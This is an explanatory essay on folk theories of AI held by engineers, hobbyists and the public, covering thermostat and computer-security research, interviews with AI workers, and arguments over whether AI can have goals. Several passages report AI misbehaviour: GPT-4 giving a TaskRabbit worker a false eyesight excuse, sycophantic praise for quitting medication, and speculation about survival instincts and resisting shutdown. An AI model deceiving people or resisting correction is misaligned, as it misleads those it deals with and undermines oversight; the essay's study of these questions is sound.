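# Folk theories of AI among engineers, hobbyists and the public, and their effect on policy

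## What folk theories are and whose theories are at issue

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something works, which people build from experience and analogy and use to decide what to do. Folk theories of artificial intelligence (AI) concern what an AI system is, whether it can have goals, and what makes it dangerous. Programmers, hobbyists, lawmakers and ordinary chatbot users all hold them. Two are common among people who know software well. The no-volition view is that AI systems have no goals or will of their own, so any danger comes from people. The weapons-first view is that military use is the AI danger to deal with first. These beliefs influence which safety measures a person will support, meaning rules or practices intended to reduce harm from AI, such as testing before release, liability, limits on use or a slowdown.

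The anthropologist Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, gave a definition of "folk theory" that is still useful. "Folk" means that a social group shares the explanation and that its members learned it from everyday experience or from one another. "Theory" means that the explanation uses abstractions, which apply to similar situations, lead to predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theories with institutionalized ones, which specialists use and learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments. A mental model is one person's working picture of a system, which they use to predict its behaviour. A frame is a shared way of interpreting a subject that makes some questions and remedies seem natural and hides others, and it need not explain any mechanism. For example, someone can think of AI as an arms race without having any idea how a model works.

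### The thermostat as valve and as switch

Kempton picked home thermostats because people aren't taught about them at school but adjust them daily, so they must have some idea of what the dial does. The evidence came from general interviews about energy in 30 Michigan households, eight more interviews with 12 people about comfort and thermostats, and two years of hourly recordings that Princeton researchers had made in 26 identical New Jersey townhouses.

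The interviews yielded two theories. People who hold the feedback theory think of the thermostat as a switch that senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. People who hold the valve theory think the dial controls how much heat comes out, like the knob on a gas burner. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to a car's accelerator. On his theory, turning the dial well past the temperature you want will warm a cold house faster, and keeping the house comfortable means balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever the family was likely to be awake, as a valve theorist would. But Kempton could not interview that family,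 and he conceded that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern.

Kempton made a rough estimate, based on small studies, that a quarter to a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The studies included one of 38 rural houses in Wales and one of 43 college students in Massachusetts. Among the students, the share who would turn the thermostat up for faster heating ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which analogies the researchers had raised beforehand.

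People who hold the valve theory do several sensible things, although engineers regard the theory as simply wrong because a thermostat is a switch. They turn the heating up when the weather gets colder, which is right in many houses because draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms. When they come home to a cold house, they set the dial high for a while. This does make them comfortable sooner, because the walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches the chosen temperature, and people near them still feel cold. They also expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, and it does, because a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband reasoned correctly from the feedback theory but had no theory of heat loss, and he concluded the opposite. He argued that the furnace would have to work so hard to reheat everything in the morning that the saving would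 vanish.

The valve theory has drawbacks too, mostly needless adjustments to the dial and fuel wasted when someone forgets to turn it back down. But the comparison separates two easily confused questions, whether a theory describes the mechanism and whether it leads its holder to act well. How well a theory guides action depends on the situation.

Kempton also explained why experts prefer the feedback theory even where it gives worse advice. A person who holds it can reach the engineer's full account by adding details, whereas a person who holds the valve theory must first abandon its central idea. It is hard to talk someone into doing that. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the thermostat for faster heat. When pressed in the interview to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night, Bill worked out a partial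 feedback theory on the spot, but seven months later he said that he had soon forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Kempton thought the spouses failed because they were trying to correct one belief when they needed to replace a whole theory, one that worked well enough and that its owner did not know he had.

In later British research, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* reported that householders held other models as well as the feedback theory, so two categories do not cover everyone. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator controls in 47 flats for a year. In about a quarter of the flats, the residents hardly touched the controls, so their beliefs about how the controls worked made little difference.

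### Hackers, viruses and the internet

Computer security resembles AI risk more closely than heating does, because much of the danger is invisible and specialists keep issuing advice about it. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight folk models among people who look after their own computers: four of viruses and other malicious software, and four of the hackers who break in. People used these models to choose security software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest.

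A person who believes that hackers go after banks and the very rich can disregard advice about securing her laptop without being lazy or stupid, because the advice seems meant for someone else. Wash argued that botnets, which are networks of hijacked home computers that criminals direct at other targets, are hard to eliminate partly because they take advantage of what folk models leave out. Someone who expects a virus to wreck the machine it infects has no reason to look for one that leaves the machine running normally.

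Wash and Rader, in *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), then surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about such beliefs. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to report protecting themselves. The survey cannot show whether firm beliefs came before precautions or after them. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that people with no definite theory are better off than people with a crude one.

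If folk models lead people to ignore good advice, teaching them how the technology works may not be enough to change what they do. *My Data Just Goes Everywhere* (Kang, Dabbish and colleagues, 2015) compared people who had a computer science or related background with people who had none. The lay participants had simpler pictures of the internet, which left out its layers and many of the organisations that handle data on the way. Participants with more detailed technical pictures saw more threats to their privacy, possibly, the researchers thought, because they knew where in the network something could go wrong. Yet the researchers found no direct relationship between technical background and what people did to protect themselves. A qualitative study like this can easily miss a moderate effect, but it does undermine the assumption that knowing how a system works will by itself make a person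 behave more safely. The finding that technical people saw more threats was about the internet and may not hold for AI.

### From thermostats to chatbots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in enormous amounts of text. Slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" come from this fact. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces how such slogans become folk theories. Several began as careful analogies or as parts of longer arguments, and people then reused them out of context as general accounts of what the systems are and could become. Lin finds some truth in each slogan, and finds the same exaggeration on the opposite side, in descriptions of chatbots as emerging minds.

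The autocomplete slogan correctly describes how the basic model learns, but it is a mistake to infer from this what a finished product can do. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens were database queries, and the results were added to the text it continued from. Kempton's distinction between adding to a theory and abandoning it applies here. Someone who thinks "it predicts the next word" can get to Lin's account by adding tools, memory and further training, but someone who thinks it *only* predicts the next word has to give up part of their theory.

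People develop these theories with others. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), which deals with drivers of semi-autonomous cars, describes how communities negotiate and contest them and how drivers keep revising their own as they use the car. The stakes are higher for these drivers than in most earlier research on folk theories of algorithms, which dealt with things like social media feeds.

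A person's folk theory can also be inconsistent. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios, and asked who was to blame for the manipulation. When the chatbot claimed an authority it did not have, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it concealed its reasoning, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Largely the same people were thus more willing to blame the model in one case than in the other. One participant, who claimed little knowledge of AI, took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" that left no room for deception. Seeing a chatbot as a neutral instrument is also a folk theory, and here it prevented suspicion that would have been useful.

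### Degrees of technical knowledge

Many of the people whose theories matter most for AI policy fall between lay users and safety researchers. These skilled non-specialists have technical training in software, engineering or machine learning but do not research AI safety. Kang and colleagues distinguished people with a computing background from everyone else, a division too coarse to identify this group.

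A web developer may use AI by sending text to a company's server and receiving text back. That developer can know a great deal about how software fails when customers use it without ever having seen a model trained. A hobbyist may run open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Hobbyists can rewrite a model's instructions, retrain it a little and compare versions at home, often with no formal schooling in the subject. A machine-learning engineer trains or adapts models, but those models may rank advertisements or read X-rays and never take an action in the world. An AI researcher outside safety may know more of the mathematics than most safety researchers do, but have read almost nothing about how a trained system might come to pursue something its makers did not want.

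People in these positions cannot be ranked on a single scale of expertise, because expertise is specific to a subject. The web developer may well understand careless deployment better than the researcher does. A scientist can be a specialist on how neural networks learn and still hold a folk theory about what armies or governments will do with them. So one can learn little from a finding about "engineers" or "AI experts" without knowing which of these people answered.

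### The dangers in dispute

Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system badly or maliciously, even when the system works as its makers intended. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing fake bank letters is misusing it, and so is an official who lets one decide benefit claims when that task is beyond its capabilities.

Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot easily stop. Many products now treat a model's output as a command, such as to send a message or change a file, and feed the result back to the model for its next step. Such a system can do damage that nobody asked for. The no-volition view holds that the system doesn't want anything, but the definition leaves that question open.

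Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers attempt this largely through further training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A common folk theory holds that this training adds a removable filter over a neutral core. Lin points out that the training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, although companies may add separate filters on top. Alignment can also fail without any loss of control. In one scenario that Shi and colleagues used, a chatbot warmly praises a user for giving up prescribed medication. Such an answer can occur without malice, and the company could presumably correct it, but neither a developer nor a patient should want it.

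Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses its say over its future. The term describes how bad the outcome is, whatever its cause. Someone who thinks machines cannot have goals may still take existential risk seriously, because people might use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone.

### Whether the label is an insult

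A fair objection to this vocabulary is that experts seldom call their own opinions folk theories. The label treats an opponent's belief as something to explain rather than answer. Kempton saw this effect in Bill, who called himself "ignorant" despite having a complete and usable theory of his thermostat, and at talks about the research, where some audience members seemed afraid to ask questions in case their own theory was wrong. The objection is stronger for AI because the experts' authority is weaker. Anyone can open a thermostat and look at the switch, but there is no similar way to settle what the AI systems of the next decade will do, and specialists disagree about it.

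The term "folk theory" is best applied to experts as well. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (Rip, 2006) applies it to scientists and policymakers, many of whom believed that the public greets every new technology with enthusiasm and then turns against it. This belief grew out of their own working experience and served their purposes at work, and they treated it as a general law and planned by it. The commentary *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* explains that such beliefs lack the systematic checking that a scientific theory might undergo. In Lin's account of AI, too, "folk" describes the kind of explanation, however sophisticated the speaker, and one researcher can hold both a technical and an informal account.

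A folk theory is one that people drew from experience, analogy or conversation, and that they act on without having systematically looked for cases where it fails. It can still be true. The Michigan farmer who told Kempton that the furnace would "kick off automatically" once the house was warm had a folk theory, and heating engineers consider it essentially correct. The same claim can be a folk theory for one person and a reasoned conclusion for another. A programmer may say that AI has no will of its own because no program he ever wrote had one, and a philosopher may say it after years of work on what having a will requires.

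Calling a belief a folk theory does not test whether it is true, and even careful authors can misuse the label. Lin counts it as a misconception to treat language models as agents with beliefs, and states flatly that they have no unified beliefs or intentions. That claim is still disputed, yet the supposed misconception appears in a table of errors beside plain mistakes about where a chatbot stores its data.

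## How technical work shapes a person's picture of AI

A programmer is generalising from his job if he says that AI has no will of its own because none of his programs had one. Other technical people have different experience to generalise from. Some have trained models, some use a chatbot for hours a day, and most hear colleagues talk about AI and have seen robots in films.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives the closest look at how people in the industry combine these ideas. It draws on 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Thirteen people took part both times, so there were 44 interviewees. About a fifth were managers. The rest included data scientists, researchers, software engineers, a lawyer, a diplomat and a salesman.

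The researchers also analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. Their software placed words that occur in similar contexts close together in a mathematical space, then picked out clusters. The researchers treated each cluster as a topic and labelled it after looking at the words nearest its centre. They drew on the topics to develop frames and used early versions of the list to prompt their interviewees. Some topics combine dangers that specialists treat separately. For example, the words nearest the centre of the topic labelled "X-risk Campaigns" include both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons".

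Anthis and colleagues identified four challenges people face in making sense of AI: keeping up with its pace, explaining it to other groups, deciding who is responsible for its effects, and making trade-offs between goals. They also found three debates. The debate over method is about whether people build AI top-down, by writing in rules, or bottom-up, by letting it learn from data. The debate over mind is about whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The debate over morality is mostly about whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

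The interviews are good evidence of how AI professionals argue, but poor evidence of how common each view is. Anthis recruited people from the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, so the sample favours senior people who are active in the online AI community. Anthis also worked alone when coding the interviewees' remarks by theme. The authors defend this as common practice in sociology, but a second coder might have sorted some remarks differently. They also did not test causation, so when an interviewee's opinion of AI seems to grow out of his work, that only illustrates how one could shape the other.

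### Software that does what it is told

An ordinary program carries out instructions that somebody wrote. If a payroll system pays a clerk twice, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and trace it to a colleague who made a mistake or a manager who asked for the wrong thing. Anyone who has fixed such faults for twenty years has good reason to distrust explanations based on what the computer wanted. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Asked for their greatest worry about AI, one replied, "Nothing, it's just a software."

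Some of the people Anthis and colleagues interviewed reasoned in much the same way. Edward called AI a "collection of methods" that the Chinese government could use to track dissidents and someone else could use to monitor whales. Paul, who had sat on an AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on a standard, blamed "the person who gave the order".

The idea that software only does what its programmers told it to do holds for part of an AI system. A language model runs on conventional code, which follows its programmers' instructions to combine the input with the model's weights and pick a next token. But no programmer wrote the weights. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the resulting behaviour can surprise them, so there may be no faulty line of code to find and no person who told the model to act that way. This doesn't show that the model has a will, but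 it does make experience with conventional software, such as payroll systems, a weak guide to whether it has one.

People who know how training works often blame the data rather than the code when an AI goes wrong. In the interviews, this was the most common answer about responsibility for harms such as biased results. Simon, who sells AI customer-service tools, guessed that a computer is only "as biased as the data that's inputted to it". Paul said more bluntly, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI." This view is nearly the same as the older theory, with a dataset in place of the instructions. Manish, a developer, thought his peers were using it as an excuse. "We just can't blindly close our eyes and say 'data in, data out,'" he said.

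People who know how models are trained draw different conclusions from that knowledge. Diana, a manager who had learned older statistical methods, pointed out that many models failed during the Covid pandemic because they had picked up correlations and not causes, and complained that people now "just want to predict, predict, predict". Others are excited by the same bottom-up learning because a large model can acquire abilities that nobody wrote into it. Anthis and colleagues noticed that optimists liked talk of "emergent abilities", a phrase that invites comparison with sudden changes in physics, while people weary of hype preferred "stochastic parrots". They class the parrot slogan as a top-down picture of AI, which seems wrong because the slogan is a complaint about systems that learn by copying what they have been exposed to.

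Technical knowledge also goes out of date. Diana said that a skill set "becomes antiquated overnight", and Marco, who works on AI policy, admitted in 2023 to difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend". Many interviewees had moved from engineering or research into senior jobs, so their picture of how a model works may well date from when they last built one.

### Tool or coworker

A chatbot replies in sentences, so using one works against what people learn from ordinary software. Diana described a first conversation with a chatbot in 2023: "I love it, but it scares me at the same time." Raymond would not call such a system an entity but would call it "an early proto-entity". Charles imagined one as an "invisible friend" who would study beside a child through twelve years of school. To Sergio, by contrast, AI was "still a tool", and talk of AI coworkers was closer to "a marketing ploy".

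Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, fits neither camp. He thought it a mistake to imagine yourself in the place of something with no subjectivity, and described a "cacophony" of ten million personalities that likely have no overarching goal. Sergio and Ryan both come close to the no-volition view, but for different reasons. Ryan seems to be reasoning about what a trained model is, so a discovery about trained models could change his mind. It would not obviously change Sergio's, because his stated reason is distrust of salesmanship. Neither remark includes the second half of the no-volition view, that any danger must therefore come from people.

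Anthis and colleagues noticed that people placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker. Earlier researchers had used two scales, one for how much the machine does by itself and one for how involved its user is. The simplification matters because a program can run for hours unsupervised, and take many steps its user never considered, without being anything like a colleague. Someone who uses only the single scale will decide that such a program isn't a sort of person and class it as a simple tool.

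Raymond thought that a tool's inability to refuse made AI more dangerous in the hands of someone "evil and creative". He wanted a system smart enough to say, "No, I'm not doing that." On his account, treating misuse as the main danger is a reason to give AI systems some power of judgement, though most people who call AI a tool don't draw that conclusion.

Fiction shapes both hopes and fears about AI. Charles hoped for the world of *Star Trek*, where Captain Kirk taps his collar and gives the computer an order, and feared that of the animated film *WALL-E*, where, as he put it, humans were slaves to technology. Technical people also use films to set their own views apart. One researcher who answered O'Donovan and colleagues had no fear of HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*. Another complained that people see AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie" when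 they ought to know roughly how it works, as they should with a car or a washing machine. This is a fair complaint about ignorance, but it is a shortcut for judging risk, because appearing in a film doesn't make a danger less likely.

None of these studies measured how films affect technical people's beliefs, but Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain and found that they both absorbed the hype around their field and added to it. They said hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than the specialists could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly when they needed money.

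### The view from the technical department

People tend to share assumptions with those they work closely with, and professional training passes these assumptions on to newcomers. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) uses the term "technological frame" for the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that a group uses to understand a technology at work. Orlikowski and Gash studied a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees, which they called Alpha. They drew on more than ninety interviews from the months in 1991 when one of its offices was getting Lotus Notes, an early system for sharing messages, documents and discussions.

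The technologists judged Notes by its capabilities, not by any particular use. Alpha's head of technology "knew in an hour" that it was a breakthrough, and he bought thousands of copies without running the usual pilots. His staff kept training to a minimum because they thought people were smart and would "figure out what to do". When asked how they knew Notes was a success, the technologists cited the number of users, servers and databases.

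The consultants wondered whether Notes was a new version of their spreadsheet. Once they had it, they asked whether it would bring in fees, who could see confidential client information, and whether a court could demand the contents. The head of technology believed that Notes raised no new issues of that kind. Alpha had bought Notes so that consultants could share expertise, but most did not use it that way during the study. Those who found a use for it mainly sent email and files.

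It was reasonable for the technologists to focus on whether the system ran, because Alpha judged them by that. They also used Notes heavily themselves to swap advice about viruses and hardware, and it worked very well for that. Their enthusiasm also spread through the work. One technologist who had "hated it" at first came to see the value of Notes during a campaign in which the team equipped an office a week. This was one firm using a product far simpler than a language model, so the case shows how such a frame can form, but not how common it is.

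Simon told Anthis and colleagues a story that could have come from Alpha. He said that when technical departments hear that someone in human resources has made a chatbot, they set out to build a far grander one, a "God bot". He tried one at a high-street bank by typing "My laptop is broken", and it did not understand. Simon sells a competing product, so he had a motive to remember this. But Pradeep described something similar in new graduates, who are used to tidy academic datasets and keen to improve a model's performance by another 1% or 1.5%, when the job requires attention to the model's effect in the world.

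This habit helps explain why people who hold the no-volition view treat AI as separate from society yet place all the danger in society. Edward defines AI as a collection of methods, so he attributes every harm to whoever applies them. He reaches this conclusion from the definition alone, without any evidence about AI systems.

People simplify the picture further when they explain their jobs to outsiders. Meera told her family that she sells data. Deepak, a data scientist, let his relatives think of him as another software engineer, since several of his uncles were software engineers and he, like them, was on his laptop all day. These explanations are sensible, but they also pass on the idea that AI is ordinary software.

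### Responsibility and speed

If nobody wrote a system's behaviour line by line, it is hard to say who should answer for it. In 2021, Simon described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody accountable for the whole. Divya agreed that responsibility was diffuse but thought that only developers who know how data flows through a system could remove its bias. Many technical people accept some responsibility in principle. Two-thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

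The interviewees found it harder to take responsibility for trade-offs. Davood denied that ethics and profit conflict, arguing that customers would refuse to use an untrustworthy model. Marco saw many trade-offs but thought his job was to set out the options for someone else to choose between. Anthis and colleagues report that participants consistently left such choices to other people and other institutions. Erik was an exception in what he did, persuading a government not to pay his own company to automate scholarship decisions at a university.

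The interviewees divided over whether to slow AI down, roughly according to whether they thought any moral question remained. Rebecca was "very disappointed" with regulators for lagging behind. Richard said that he already had his ethics covered, and Sergio said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". Those who did discuss morality mostly focused on either the benefits or the risks. By contrast, in a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 40.9% of AI scientists and 21.2% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. Perhaps people report mixed feelings on a questionnaire that covers both subjects but leave them out of a conversation.

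### The certainty trough

Technical work may also affect how sure people are of their views. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people surest of a technology are those one step away from it, who use or promote it without having made it. They see its performance figures but not the awkward tests and judgement calls behind them. The makers know about these and are often unsure of the technology. Uncertainty is also higher among people further away, who distrust the institutions behind the technology or favour a rival to it. The title refers to the dip at one step away on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

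Alpha's head of technology fits this pattern well. He had bought Notes rather than built it, and an hour was enough to convince him. In AI, the people most likely to be in the dip are skilled non-specialists who build products on another company's model, and the managers who buy those products.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds for AI. They quote the phrase "distance lends enchantment" and say that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. Their survey cannot establish this, because finding a trough requires measuring how sure people are in at least three groups at different distances from the technology. The survey measured what researchers think, and its only comparison group is the British public.

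The survey found diverse views among researchers, which is different from uncertainty. If half of all researchers were certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person across most mental work, was coming, and the other half were certain that it was not, the field would be divided but nobody in it would be unsure. In the survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Some of those who chose neither may have been undecided, but others may have objected to the term, which the survey left undefined. The mixed feelings in Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey don't establish uncertainty either, since a person can be certain that AI brings both great risks and great benefits.

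The closest available measure of uncertainty suggests the opposite. Asked whether companies may train models on publicly available text and images, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", against 5% of the researchers. This is weak evidence, because the question is about what companies should be allowed to do, and many members of the public had probably never thought about it. The trough also predicts a very uncertain public. It differs from the simpler theory in what it predicts about the people in between, whom O'Donovan and colleagues did not survey as a group.

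The survey may have included some people at the bottom of the trough without identifying them. Invitations went to people who had recently published AI papers, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study them. Of those who replied, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, whereas a handful of large companies make the most advanced models. A university researcher who experiments on one of those models produces knowledge about it but had no part in making it, and so could belong on the edge of the trough or at the bottom.

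Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, also found it hard to separate the producers of models from their users. She found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. So even if the makers of AI turn out to be the least certain group, that alone would not make them the best judges. Galanos cautions against applying the certainty trough to AI uncritically, because not everyone who works on AI is trying to produce new knowledge. His finding about funding is another reason for caution, since specialists who exaggerate to win grants will sound surer than they are.

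A person can warn publicly that AI might cause harm without being sure that it will. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, examined the eminent scientists and entrepreneurs who presented AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and questioned how much they knew about AI. But a few of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named the same threat as their greatest worry, so distance from technical work doesn't fully explain the concern.

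In a proper test, researchers would ask the same questions of people who train large models, the developers and managers who rely on them, and the public. Respondents would give probabilities instead of saying whether they agree, and the questions would cover things that will be settled within a year or two, such as which tasks the next models will be able to do. Once the outcomes were known, researchers could check whether the most confident group was also the most accurate.

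## The argument that AI has no will of its own

People usually state the no-volition view in a sentence or two and leave some of its steps unsaid. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system is a computer program, and a program does what people made it to do.
2. So any goal that an AI system seems to have is really the goal of the people who built it or use it.
3. Something with no goals of its own will not try to gain power, resist correction or harm anyone.
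4. Something that does not try to do these things is dangerous only because of what people do with it.
5. So the danger from AI comes only from people.

The argument opens with the claim that a program does what people made it to do. This can mean that the computer carries out the program's instructions exactly, or that the program does what its makers intended. The argument depends on the second meaning, but only the first is certain, because bugs make programs do things their makers did not intend.

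The word "people" in the conclusion is ambiguous too. A bridge has no will, but it can collapse because of a crack that nobody noticed. Someone who blames people for the collapse is including well-meaning engineers who made a mistake. If the conclusion includes them, it is nearly always true, but it doesn't rule out loss of control, because developers who build a system they cannot stop are also people. If "people" means only those who use AI badly or maliciously, the conclusion does rule out loss of control, but the argument doesn't account for accidents.

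### From Lovelace to Samuel

The idea that a machine only does what people tell it to is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was writing about originality and did not mention will or danger.

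Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Lady Lovelace's Objection". He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He argued that people who think machines can never surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also proposed building a machine that learns as a child does, and expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it. Turing thus distinguished knowing a machine's rules from knowing how it will behave, but he did not show that a machine can want something.

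In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen. People could in theory criticise a machine's conduct, he wrote, but their criticism might come long after it mattered. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had written a draughts program that learned to play better than he did, disagreed in the journal *Science* that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, and its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Samuel argued that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

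Samuel's reply contains most of the modern view that AI has no will of its own. He also concedes that a machine can have "subsidiary intentions", which are intermediate aims that it works out from the aim it was given and that its programmer may never have thought of.

### Four quick reasons

People who hold the view today give different reasons for it, and rebutting one often doesn't rebut the others. The simplest reason is that software is mechanical. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI is "a computer program like any other". Some add that programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This is often untrue of chatbots, which, as Lin explains, commonly pick each token partly at random. But whether a program is deterministic doesn't settle whether it has a will. Picking at random doesn't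 give it one, and a chess program that always gives the same reply to the same position still plays to win.

A second reason is that a language model only predicts text, so what looks like scheming is a plausible continuation of a story. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story often told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out, and told him that it had poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, researchers had instructed the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and stepped in when it lost track of the job. The excuse was also a likely one for the model to generate, because many people with poor eyesight complain about these puzzles online.

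This fairly corrects Harari, who left out the people who set the task. But the excuse was still false, and it would mislead the worker just as much if it came from text prediction. Predicted text can also serve as a command to other software, as in Lin's genetics example. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who considers chatbots' survival instinct an illusion, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

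Others argue that only a living or conscious being can have goals. Andreessen wrote that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because "it's not alive" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gave Quanta Magazine a more careful version. He argued that a system cares about its survival only if it has something like a body, whose parts depend on one another and will fail unless the system maintains them. A chatbot's words don't affect whether it continues to exist. Di Paolo said a robot that did care about its survival would be a poor servant and might refuse to go to Mars.

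Few specialists think that today's systems are conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 survey in which about 82% of professional philosophers rejected the idea or leaned against it. But a lack of consciousness rules out a will only if goals require consciousness, and some people who deny that AI has a will think goals don't require it. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry counts a moth's deceptive wing markings as real deception, though the moth has no idea what it is doing.

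The last of these reasons is that people could always turn a machine off, even if it had bad goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from a 2018 book. He notes that an astronaut in *2001* disables HAL with a screwdriver. His advice about a malevolent computer that nobody could tamper with is "Don't build one." This is sound advice, but a switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, a difficulty Wiener had raised in 1960.

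### The argument from evolution

The most developed case for the no-volition view starts with the origin of human drives. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker wrote. Natural selection gave humans both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources, but a designed system need not have that desire. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They noted that orangutans are among the cleverest animals and live largely alone, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They argued that even if armies of robots fought a world war, the robots would still be under human command and only humans would be to blame.

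Andreessen uses the same argument. In a passage that appears in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI has not been through billions of years of struggle for survival. AI, he wrote, is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, points out that the optimists' reasoning oddly implies that humans might have something to fear from intelligent creatures that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not from any intelligence they build themselves.

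Boudry has since stated the argument more precisely. He thinks the word "goal" covers two different things. An evolved creature has lasting drives that hold across situations and belong to a self it works to preserve, whereas a digital system has "myopic, narrow, circumscribed, context-dependent targets" and no self to protect. Genes have interests, in a sense, because a gene that promotes its own copying becomes more common. Once a company has released a chatbot, nothing about its future depends on whether it fools anyone. "These systems don't 'want' anything beyond what has been programmed into them," he writes, and they will sit idle forever if nobody asks them for anything.

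On this account, the safety researchers are the ones with a folk theory. Boudry argues that knowing how neural networks work doesn't make someone an expert on what it is to have a goal, which biologists and psychologists have studied for much longer. He says AI specialists make up for this lack of expertise by imagining a mind like their own. This criticism counts against stories in which a machine becomes proud, resentful or hungry for status.

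The argument is weaker against the fear that a system will pursue an assigned task too hard. Zador and LeCun deny only that AI has goals of its own, and they accept that it can serve "whatever goals we set for it". "Programmed" is also the wrong word for what a language model picks up in training, where rewards for success at a task can produce a persistence that has nothing to do with survival. Boudry partly accepts this. He compares AI developers to dog breeders, who for thousands of years selected the animals they liked without understanding the genetics. He also thinks that AI systems left to copy themselves freely could eventually evolve drives, and he supports a ban on releasing systems that can copy themselves.

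### Wanting and goal-directed behaviour

Much of the disagreement comes from using "want" for both a feeling and a pattern of behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the second sense with a chess program, an example that Freire and colleagues retell. Predicting the program's next move from its code or circuits would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that your bishop is a threat. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. You treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what would be rational given them.

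Freire and colleagues stress that adopting the intentional stance doesn't commit you to any view of what the system really is. Dennett went further in other work, and held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. You don't have to accept that claim to predict that a chess program will defend its queen, even though it feels no attachment to the piece.

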